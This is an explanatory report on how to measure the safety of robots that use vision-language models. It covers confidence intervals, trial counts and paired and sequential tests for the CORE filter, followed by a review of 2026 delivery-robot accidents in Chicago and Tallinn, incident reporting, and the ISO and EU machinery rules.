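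where *p* is the observed share of successes, *n* is the number of trials and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For CORE's 28 successes in 30, the interval runs from 79 to 98 per cent.

A simpler formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works well for tests with hundreds or thousands of questions, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it for language models. For CORE it would give 84 to 102 per cent, although a rate can't exceed 100 per cent. After 30 passes in 30 trials, it would give exactly 100 per cent, with no uncertainty.

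| Unsafe trials | Passed | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, simulation | 29 of 30 | 83–99% |
| CORE, simulation | 28 of 30 | 79–98% |
| No Context, simulation | 5 of 30 | 7–34% |
| Geometric, simulation | 0 of 30 | 0–11% |
| CORE on Spot | 13 of 15 | 62–96% |

Ravichandran and colleagues cite CORE's 93 per cent success rate as empirical support for their mathematical bound, under which at least 90 per cent of trips are safe. The result is consistent with that bound, since a system with a true rate of 90 per cent would pass 28 or more of 30 trials in 41 per cent of such experiments. But a system with a true rate of 80 per cent would do so in 4 per cent of them, which is too often to rule that rate out. Raising the lower end of the interval above 90 per cent with the same share of successes would take more than 310 trials.

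The gap between CORE and the Geometric baseline is almost certainly real. If the two were equally good, a split as extreme as 28 to 0 in CORE's favour would occur about four times in 10¹⁵ experiments. CORE and the Oracle differ by a single trial. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates that an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60 and 70 per cent requires about 356 trials of each system. The same calculation for 93.3 and 96.7 per cent gives about 670 trials of each.

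Few robotics experiments are that large. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands, quotes a warning from a team at the Toyota Research Institute that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". That team runs 50 physical trials per task for each system and 200 in simulation. Scores for single tasks are especially uncertain. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, runs ten trials per task and estimates an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50 per cent. It recommends at least 100 trials for any conclusion about one task, whereas CORE had five.

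### When nothing goes wrong

A perfect record also leaves room for failures. If a robot fails in a share *q* of trials, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *q* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Thirty trials without a failure therefore still allow a failure rate of about 10 per cent. (The table's 11 per cent for zero successes is slightly higher because the Wilson interval is two-sided.)

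The approximation is poor below about 20 trials, where the exact formula is better. SALSA, the navigation model that researchers retrained to give people more room, had no collisions in five trials with a pedestrian. By the exact formula, its true collision rate in that scenario could be as high as 45 per cent.

A tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. At five minutes per trial, including reset time, that takes 250 hours. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials. A simulator can run that many overnight, but the result then applies only to simulated conditions.

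### Five repeats of six tasks

All of these calculations treat trials as independent, but CORE's 30 unsafe trials are five repeats of six tasks. If CORE recognises a line of cones from one starting position, it will probably recognise the same cones from another. Miller describes a sliding scale for such groups. At one end, the outcomes of the repeats are unrelated and all 30 trials count. At the other, repeats of a task always turn out the same way and the tester has only six observations. The interval is 79 to 98 per cent with 30 observations and 53 to 99 per cent with six.

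CORE missed the wet floor sign once and recognised it four times, so its repeats did not always agree, and the answer lies somewhere between these extremes. The answer also depends on what the tester wants to know. All 30 trials help to estimate the chance of passing these same six hazards from a new starting position. The number of different hazards matters much more when the tester wants to predict performance on hazards in a hospital that CORE has never seen.

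The random starting positions change the robot's view of each hazard, but not the hazard or the room. They also change where the robot is when the VLM takes each reading, which matters because the readings are about 1.5 metres apart.

Repeated attempts at the same instruction can have correlated outcomes, as they did in the physical trials of MemVLN, the humanoid's navigation system. Wang and colleagues report that the full version succeeded in 4, 1, 2, 0, 1 and 4 of five attempts at its six instructions. The variance of these counts is 2.3 times what would be expected if every attempt had independently had the same 40 per cent chance of success, so the 30 attempts carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. The interval for the success rate is 25 to 58 per cent if all 30 attempts are treated as independent, but 5 to 75 per cent if the six instructions are treated as the observations.

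Even that correction is rough, because six groups are too few to measure the variation between groups well. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, warns that such corrections can be unreliable when there are few runs. It advises testers to use whole runs as the unit of analysis or account for dependence within each run.

A better remedy is to test more hazards with fewer trials of each. Miller works through an example in which the chance of success varies evenly from zero to one across questions. If hazards vary in the same way, 30 trials give a margin of 27 points either way when split evenly among six hazards, and 18 points when each trial tests a different hazard. Even unlimited trials of the six hazards would leave a margin of 23 points.

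Testing more hazards would also check the weakest assumption in CORE's mathematical bound. The bound fails if 10 per cent of hazards are ones the VLM never recognises. In the experiment, CORE passed at least one of its five trials on each of the six hazards. By the formula behind the rule of three, this result is still consistent with CORE failing every time on up to 39 per cent of hazards, and even that figure assumes that the six were chosen at random. To support the 3.3 per cent that Ravichandran and colleagues allow for such hazards, a tester would need to try about 90 different hazards and find none that CORE always misses.

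### Running two systems on the same episodes

A tester comparing two systems can learn more from each trial by running both on the same episodes. Some corridors are hard for any robot, and if each system gets its own random selection, one may get easier corridors by chance.

Suppose a tester runs two safety filters in the same 30 corridors, each with a different hazard. Filter A passes 20 and filter B passes 26. If the tester looks only at these totals, a difference of at least this size would occur by chance about 12 per cent of the time between equally good filters. McNemar's test instead looks at the corridors where the filters disagree:

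| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 20 | 0 |
| A fails | 6 | 4 |

The 24 corridors where both filters pass or both fail don't show which is better. If the filters were equally good, each of the other six would be equally likely to favour A or B. The chance of all six favouring the same filter would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3 per cent, so the evidence for B is now fairly strong. If the filters had instead disagreed on twelve corridors, with B passing nine and A three, the totals would still be 26 and 20, but the chance of a split at least that uneven would be 15 per cent. Pairing helps when the same corridors are difficult for both systems.

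Testing both versions on the same episodes roughly halves the uncertainty in VLN-SAFE. With sliding disabled, adding the guard to the agent ETP-R1 turned 173 failures into successes and 46 successes into failures, a net gain of 6.9 points over 1,839 episodes. The paired calculation gives an uncertainty of about 1.5 points either way. If each version had run on separate episodes, the uncertainty would be about 3.2 points, and reaching the same precision would take more than four times as many episodes.

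Pairing the trials can't establish a statistically significant difference between CORE and the Oracle. In the most favourable case, the two disagreed on one unsafe trial, and McNemar's test needs at least six disagreements, all in the same direction, to give a p-value below 0.05.

### Getting more from fewer trials

Testers who check the results as they come in and stop once one system is clearly ahead raise the risk of a false result from an ordinary statistical test, because each check is another chance for one system to be ahead by luck. Five evenly spaced checks raise that risk from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent.

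*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called STEP that allows for these looks. The tester first sets a maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of wrongly declaring a winner. Software then works out, for every possible score after each pair of trials, whether to stop or continue. STEP spreads the risk evenly, so with a 5 per cent risk and a maximum of 500 trials, each step may use 0.01 per cent.

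STEP reduces the number of trials most when the difference between two systems is large. Two versions of a towel-folding robot succeeded in 56 and 92 per cent of 50 trials each, and STEP would have stopped after 19 to 23 trials of each, depending on the maximum number of trials allowed. In another experiment, with success rates of 59 and 68 per cent, the comparison remained undecided after 100 trials each, and settling it would probably require setting the maximum at 500. Snyder and colleagues report that STEP needs up to 32 per cent fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. On a set of three simulated tasks, it needed 392 trials of each system, compared with 554 and 578 for two older methods, though an older method needed slightly fewer on two of those tasks.

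STEP would probably have distinguished CORE from the Geometric baseline in fewer than ten trials of each, leaving the remaining trials for new hazards. But STEP assumes that trials are independent. If the first ten all used the line of cones, stopping early would show only that CORE is better with those cones. The tester should therefore shuffle the tasks and preferably avoid repeats.

A successor called N-SCORE replaces pass or fail with a graded score. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that it needs up to 70 per cent fewer trials than fixed-size tests and up to 50 per cent fewer than sequential pass-or-fail tests. For a delivery robot, the score could be its smallest distance from a person. But because N-SCORE compares averages, a robot that usually stays two metres away but occasionally hits someone could score better than one that always stays one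 metre away.

Testers can also choose which tasks to repeat. *JustRUA* (2026), which tests robots controlled by GPT-6, ran 42 tasks in eight rounds to find those whose scores varied most between layouts. It then repeated mostly those tasks. The resulting 111 runs gave a steadier overall score than three runs of every task, which would take 126 runs.

Another way to save physical trials is to combine them with simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run each physical trial a second time in a matching simulation and use the differences to correct a much larger set of simulated trials:

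estimated real score = average of all simulated trials + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs.

If the delivery robot scores 90 per cent in 700 simulated corridors, but its physical trials score on average 8 points lower than the matching simulations, the corrected estimate is 82 per cent. More simulated trials can make this estimate more precise, but they don't reduce the uncertainty in the 8-point correction, which depends on the number of physical trials.

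In tests of a robot arm picking up 60 different objects, the method narrowed a 90 per cent interval from 18.7 to 16 points. By Badithela and colleagues' measure, physical trials alone would have taken over 25 per cent more effort to reach that precision, and the method saved over 20 per cent with a second system. In the first experiment, they averaged the five trials with each object and counted the average as one result, which avoids the problem with repeats.

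Simulation reduces the number of physical trials needed only if simulated scores predict real ones. The method helped in two cases, where the correlations between simulated and real scores were 0.72 and 0.59, but not in a third, where the correlation was about −0.05. If simulated and real scores vary equally, the correlation has to exceed 0.5 for the correction to be less noisy than the physical results alone. CORE might not meet this condition, because its most common failure on Spot, putting rules in the wrong place, happened only once in 60 simulated trials.

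### From failures per hazard to accidents per kilometre

A precise failure rate for CORE's unsafe tasks would still not be an accident rate, because in those tasks the nominal controller always heads into danger. How often that happens in service depends on exposure, meaning how far the robot drives and what it meets on the way. For one kind of hazard, the calculation is

accidents per kilometre = hazards met per kilometre × share in which the controller proposes to enter × share of those in which the filter fails × share of entries that cause an accident.

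Only the third number comes from the unsafe trials. As an illustration, assume that a hospital robot meets a wet floor once every two kilometres, that its shortest route crosses the wet area one time in four, and that one entry in 100 leads to an injury, for instance because the robot slides into someone. With CORE's failure rate of 2 in 30, the result is

1/2 × 1/4 × 2/30 × 1/100 = 1/12,000,

or one injury every 12,000 kilometres. The Geometric baseline, which never prevented a violation, would cause one every 800 kilometres. The confidence interval for CORE's failure rate runs from about 2 to 21 per cent, so the small number of trials alone stretches the estimate from one injury every 3,800 kilometres to one every 43,000. The assumed numbers could easily be wrong by a larger factor.

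An operator could replace most of the assumptions with records from ordinary service. The robot's logs can supply the distance travelled and every movement the nominal controller proposed, including those the filter blocked. Someone would have to check a sample of the camera images for hazards, because the VLM's log leaves out the ones it missed. The operator should keep separate figures for each type of hazard and for busy and quiet hours. The share of entries that cause an injury is the hardest number to get, because it requires either many entries or a study of what happens after one.

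Exposure also changes how much false alarms matter. CORE wrongly blocked one of 30 safe trials. If an ordinary trip is 500 metres long and resembles those trials, the robot will fail to complete a delivery about once every 15 kilometres. Under the assumptions above, it will enter a wet area once every 120 kilometres. Staff would therefore see the robot stop for no reason about eight times as often as they would see it enter a wet area, and they might be tempted to switch the filter off.

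The rule of three also applies to distance if an operator skips the calculation and counts injuries directly. To show that a robot causes fewer than one injury per 12,000 kilometres, the operator would need about 36,000 kilometres without an injury. One robot driving ten kilometres a day would take almost ten years. A fleet of 100 could do it in 36 days, but if most of that distance were through empty corridors at night, the record would show little about the robots' safety during visiting hours.

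## Accidents on sidewalks and the tests required before deployment

Some fleets have already driven much farther than 36,000 kilometres. Starship Technologies, which makes small delivery robots for sidewalks, claims 24 million kilometres and 11 million deliveries in seven countries, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Lieferroboter baut Unfall mit Bus und fährt weiter* (2026). Robots that travel this far meet situations that no tester thought to build. Two accidents in 2026 involved a glass wall, and a third involved a red light after dark. CORE's twelve tasks include neither hazard.

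### Two bus shelters in Chicago

Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics run about 100 food-delivery robots in Chicago under a city pilot program. In March 2026, a robot from each company smashed the glass of a bus shelter. Neither crash injured anyone.

Reports differ on when the crashes happened. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567* (2026) dates the Serve crash to Sunday 22 March, while Popular Science dates it to Monday 23 March. The Coco crash followed on Tuesday 24 March. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), an article republished by a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, gives about 4 p.m. for the first crash and 8:30 a.m. for the second. But in The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*, the head of a nearby company, who supplied security footage of the first crash, says it happened in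 the morning. A separate entry in the AI Incident Database puts the second at about 4 p.m., so the republished article has probably swapped the two times. The times matter for recreating the crashes because both companies blame poor visibility.

Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, told reporters that the robot has three sensors so that if one fails, the others can catch the error, but that this time all three failed at once. As with repeated VLM readings, extra sensors help much less if they tend to miss the same things. A robotics engineer told The Food Institute that laser light passes through glass or bounces away from the sensor, and that stereo cameras need surface texture to measure depth. A third sensor that depends on light may therefore add little protection. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania are working on an ultrasonic sensor, because sound does not pass through glass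 the way light does.

After the crash, Serve changed its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters. This rule is contextual because it applies even where the sensors detect nothing. A VLM might be able to supply such a rule itself by recognising a shelter from its roof and bench, but a system like CORE would still have to place the rule on the map. If the distance estimates for the glass pane came from whatever stood behind it, the forbidden area could end up several metres too far back.

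Coco gave a different explanation. It said that dim light made the glass hard for the sensors to detect, but also that a remote operator decided to steer around one of the shelter's posts and through the shelter. Coco responded with more training and an instruction never to drive through bus shelters. A safety filter could also check an operator's commands, but it would have to detect the shelter, and the operator presumably thought the way was clear.

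### A red light in Tallinn

In the third accident, at about 6 p.m. on Monday 26 October 2026, a Starship robot delivering for Bolt entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn on a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, and standing passengers fell. The bus still hit the robot and pushed it along the road. The transport company TLT reported up to nine injured passengers, according to ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*.

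The bus company gave that number as a maximum. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) changes it to "at least nine". According to ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*, no passenger asked for an ambulance when the driver offered to call one, though TLT later received a complaint about one passenger's health.

El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* lists several possible causes given by Starship's chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo. It was dark, and a lit billboard stood behind the traffic lights. From the robot's position, the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up, which made them harder to tell apart. The robot's light sensor was also not working properly. The lack of approaching vehicles may also have influenced the robot's decision to cross.

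The last point suggests a second failure, because a bus was coming. A robot that misreads a signal can still avoid an accident if it detects the traffic, but this one either failed to detect the bus or estimated that it was far enough away.

TLT accused the robot of fleeing. Starship replied that the robot had contacted its support team, which moved it to the curb, where it waited for about ten minutes. The company saw the bus leave and no emergency vehicles arrive, so it considered the matter closed. In Estonia, a robot's operator must call emergency services if the operator can recognise, for example through a camera, that someone has been injured. A camera on a knee-high robot would be unlikely to show passengers lying on the floor of a bus.

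Starship has since routed its robots away from the junction while it investigates, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*.

### Whether the robots used VLMs

It is unknown whether any of the three robots used a VLM. *Scaling Physical AI for Sidewalk Autonomy* (Zhou, 2025) describes Coco's plan to train a navigation model on video from its fleet, and Coco Robotics' *Autonomy at Coco* describes a similar goal, but neither mentions a VLM.

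Robotics 24/7's *Serve Robotics acquires Vayu Robotics* reports that Serve has bought Vayu and plans to use Vayu's foundation models (large models trained on broad data) in its third-generation robots. NVIDIA's *Robotics and Edge AI* also describes this work as under way. A foundation model for navigation may or may not be a VLM, and neither page identifies what was running on the robot that hit the shelter. Starship has blamed lighting and a sensor but has not said what kind of model its robots use to read traffic signals.

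The accidents are therefore evidence about the hazards a robot with a VLM would meet on the same streets, but they cannot show whether a VLM would have made the outcome better or worse.

### Hazards that the benchmarks lack

The accidents and complaints point to four kinds of harm that existing tests hardly cover:

| Hazard | Example | Related test | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear glass | The two bus shelters | VLN-SAFE, which counts contact on simulated routes | The trouble that real sensors have with glass |
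| Traffic signals at night | The red light in Tallinn | DynamicVLN, with simulated roads and traffic | Whether the agent obeys a signal |
| Blocked sidewalks | A cluster of Coco robots | CORE's safe tasks, which a stationary robot fails | The people who cannot get past |
| Harm without contact | The bus passengers | DPed-VLN, which counts contact with pedestrians | Anyone the robot does not touch |

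A tester could turn the Tallinn crossing into eight matched scenes by varying whether the signal is red or green, whether the billboard is lit or dark, and whether the road is empty or has a bus approaching. A robot that waits at a red light only when a bus is coming is reacting to the traffic, not the signal. If it waits at a red light when the billboard is dark but crosses when the billboard is lit, the fault is in how it reads the signal.

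Blocked sidewalks may be the most common problem. Obstruction was the biggest theme in complaints to a residents' petition in Chicago, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*. On 31 August 2026, a group of Coco robots clogged a sidewalk there. Coco said an error had caused several robots leaving their station to reroute at the same time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Each robot might have passed a test if tested alone. A collision count would also leave out a wheelchair user who has to enter the road to get around a stationary robot.

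Harm without contact is also measurable. If a vehicle is travelling at speed *v* and the robot enters its path at distance *d*, the driver has to brake at a rate of at least

*v*²/(2*d*)

to avoid a collision, ignoring reaction time. For a bus at 10 metres per second (36 kilometres per hour), that is 1 metre per second squared if the robot appears 50 metres ahead, and 2.5 if it appears 20 metres ahead. A simulator could record this figure for every vehicle and cyclist that has to brake for the robot. It would then register the danger to the bus passengers even if the bus stopped without touching anything.

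Delivery robots on sidewalks can also move much faster than the robot in CORE's tests, which travelled at 0.35 metres per second. Serve and Coco told CBS News that their robots in Chicago are limited to 5 miles per hour, or 2.2 metres per second. At that speed, a robot would travel almost 12 metres in the 5.2 seconds CORE takes to turn an image into an enforced rule. CORE only maps hazards up to seven metres away, so the robot would reach a hazard such as a shelter before the rule took effect. Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, gives its newest robots a top speed of 11 miles per hour.

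### One collision in a million miles

After the shelter crash, Coco stated that it was the first time in more than one million miles of deliveries that one of its robots had hit "a structure like this". A single event leaves a wide range of possible rates. Suppose that crashes of this kind happen at random, with an average of *m* per million miles. The highest *m* that fits the record is the one at which the chance of seeing no more than one crash is 2.5 per cent:

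e^(−*m*)(1 + *m*) = 0.025, which gives *m* = 5.57.

The lowest is the one at which the chance of seeing at least one crash is 2.5 per cent:

1 − e^(−*m*) = 0.025, which gives *m* = 0.025.

The 95 per cent range therefore runs from one crash in about 180,000 miles to one in about 40 million. This assumes that the distance is exactly a million miles and that Coco knows of every such crash.

The claim also covers only collisions with structures like bus shelters, so it excludes pedestrians, cars and the canal from which someone recovered a Coco robot in July 2025. A person always monitors each Coco robot remotely, while Serve's robots mostly drive themselves, according to WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago’s food delivery robots* (2026). Coco's million miles therefore reflect its robots and operators together, and nobody could use them to predict how the robots would do alone.

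The miles may also come from places with fewer bus shelters. The Spokesman-Review reports that the two companies together logged nearly 30,000 miles in Chicago in 2025. If we assume they drove another 30,000 miles by 24 March 2026, they hit two shelters in about 60,000 miles. The same method gives a range from one crash in about 8,000 miles to one in about 250,000. This overlaps with the range for Coco's whole fleet, so it doesn't prove that Chicago is more dangerous. The estimated crash rate is probably also too high, because two crashes close together prompted the estimate.

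Starship claims that its robots had crossed the Tallinn junction successfully more than 4,000 times before the accident. One accident in about 4,000 crossings fits a true rate anywhere from one in 700 to one in 160,000. But Starship may count any crossing without an accident as successful, including any made on red while the road was empty. Many of the crossings must also have been in daylight, when the billboard would have been less of a problem. Estonia had put its clocks back the day before the accident, so the evening rush hour had just become darker.

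Other company figures do not measure safety. NVIDIA says Serve has made over 100,000 deliveries with a completion rate of 99.8 per cent, but a delivery counts as completed even if the robot knocks someone over on the way.

Small pilots have clean safety records, but the records are short. *Pilot results* (Carey, 2022) reports that four pilots in US cities and counties had no pedestrian safety incidents in 3,000 trips. By the rule of three, this is consistent with a rate of up to one incident per 1,000 trips. Each city also had fewer than ten robots, which Streetsblog SF (2022) gives as a possible reason for the lack of conflicts with pedestrians.

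### Who counts the accidents

Chicago has one of the better reporting systems. Its permit requires delivery robot companies to report injuries, and two city departments review the companies' monthly reports. The companies reported only a handful of safety incidents for 2025. Residents had sent more than 350 incident reports to the petition's website by 8 December 2025, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025), and over 1,000 by May 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

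Neither count is a good estimate of the number of accidents. The petition attracts people who dislike the robots, nobody has verified the entries, and many describe a blocked path. The companies may leave out events they don't know about or don't consider serious. One man tripped over a Serve robot and told reporters he needed stitches and a tetanus shot. Serve's representative said he had walked away without visible marks, though the company later processed a claim for him. CBS News describes what appears to be the same accident, in which the man hit his eyelid on the flag that makes the robot easier to see.

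In December 2025 the city added a category for the robots to 311, its complaint line, giving residents a channel that neither the companies nor the petitioners control. A useful public record would combine these complaints with the companies' reports and the distance the robots drove in each neighbourhood.

Official records of delivery robot accidents can fill slowly. In the week of the bus accident, Maria Pashkevich of Estonia's Transport Administration said that the country's register contained no accidents in which a delivery robot had caused casualties, but that some may have gone unreported to the police. Accidents on private property can be just as hard to find. 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize* describes an injury to an employee at Arizona State University, which the outlet learned about from a police report.

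Independent databases help, but they rely mostly on press reports. The Machine Record's entry on Tallinn cites four articles and no document from a regulator or court. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Serve crash dates from more than three months after the crash and is based on a single article. Such databases probably miss minor injuries, such as a bruised ankle, which attract less coverage than a video of a robot smashing a bus shelter.

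For warehouses and hospitals, accident records depend on what employers must report. US employers have to tell the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, about a work-related death within eight hours, and about an amputation, the loss of an eye or an admission to hospital within 24 hours. These rules don't cover a nurse who needs only an ice pack after being knocked over by a delivery robot, or a hospital visitor, who is not an employee. The reports also don't include how far the site's robots have driven, so they can't be used to calculate an accident rate per mile. Serve has operated the hospital robot Moxi since it acquired Diligent Robotics in January 2026, so it now holds mileage and incident records for both sidewalks and hospital corridors.

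Accident records almost never include near misses or remote interventions. Serve's supervisors can help its robots at intersections, where a mistake could be most serious, so its accident record partly reflects the supervisors' help. The companies probably have much of this information already. Zhou describes Coco's plan to use every remote operator intervention as training data, so Coco would need to record when each one happened and what the robot was doing. A city could require companies to report the number of near misses and interventions as a condition of the permit.

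### Two cylinders and a million hours

Operators can learn from accidents only after robots are on the street. Safety standards set out what a manufacturer should check beforehand.

The 2023 edition of ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, including mobile robots that carry goods around warehouses. Its test for detecting people uses two cylinders. One lies across the truck's path like a person on the floor, and is 20 centimetres across and 60 centimetres long. The other stands upright like a leg, and is 7 centimetres across and 40 centimetres high. The truck has to detect each cylinder and stop in time. The standard also covers brakes, stability, emergency stops and the layout of the site, with extra precautions where there is too little room for a person beside the truck.

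The function that detects people also has to reach performance level d, which means an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers calculate this rate from the failure rates of components and from how well the system detects its own faults. They don't demonstrate it by driving, because by the rule of three that would take three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years for one robot running day and night.

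They can't do this for a VLM, because its errors don't come from parts that wear out. Suppose a robot with CORE meets one hazard an hour that its nominal controller would drive into. At a rate of 2 failures in 30, it would enter an unsafe area about once every 15 hours. The comparison with a million hours is rough, because performance level d mainly concerns equipment faults, while CORE's failures came from misreading images taken by a working camera. But even a benchmark score of 99 per cent would not come close to closing the gap.

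A benchmark score also applies to a particular model on particular images or simulated routes. It doesn't measure whether the brakes hold a fully loaded robot on a ramp, or whether the robot stops when a cable breaks. The standard's tests apply to the finished machine.

ISO 3691-4 does not cover the added hazards of areas open to the public. ISO 13482 fits a robot in a hospital lobby more closely. It was published in 2014 for personal care robots, and its revision extends it to service robots more generally. The standard requires the manufacturer to identify the hazards of the robot's intended tasks, reduce the risks and verify the result through inspection, measurement, practical tests and examination of the software. The practical tests can cover, for example, stability on a slope, braking and obstacle detection.

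The 2014 edition also addresses wrong decisions by an autonomous robot, which the manufacturer can make less likely or less harmful. This comes closer to contextual safety than the cylinder test does, but the standard doesn't specify any test with a wet floor sign, a line of cones or a red light. These are tested only if the manufacturer includes them in its own risk assessment.

A robot could therefore pass the cylinder test and still take the shortcut behind the sign in the hospital corridor. Passing also would not show that it can detect a glass wall, because the cylinders represent people. The paired corridor described earlier could fill part of this gap if a manufacturer included it in the risk assessment and used enough different signs and floors to make the result informative.

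### Learned safety functions in the EU

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. The same applies to such systems built into a machine.

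It is unclear whether this wording covers a typical VLM. The model is trained with machine learning, but its parameters usually stay fixed while the robot is working, so one could argue that its behaviour no longer evolves. A system that keeps learning from remote operators' corrections fits better, at least if it updates itself while in service.

The VLM also has to ensure a safety function. It does in CORE, because the filter relies on the VLM's rules. In many other robots, a certified laser scanner stops the robot for people while a VLM chooses the route. The manufacturer could then treat the scanner as the safety function and the VLM as ordinary navigation software. The outside body would not have to assess whether the VLM recognises a wet floor, but the manufacturer would still have to address that risk in its own assessment.

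The regulation also requires machines that move by themselves to work inside a protected zone or be able to detect people, animals and other obstacles that could create a danger. Where a supervisor is needed, that person must be able to stop the machine remotely or move it to a safe position. The manufacturer must make it possible to record data on the decisions of software-based safety systems and to keep the data for one year. National authorities can request these records, which the public would not automatically see, to check that a machine complies. The records could help them examine an accident like the one in Tallinn.

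The regulation sets goals and leaves most of the test methods to technical standards. An outside body assessing a filter like CORE's would have to decide which hazards to include, how many examples of each are enough and what rate of misses is acceptable. It would also need to decide how much of the assessment to repeat when the manufacturer switches to a newer VLM.
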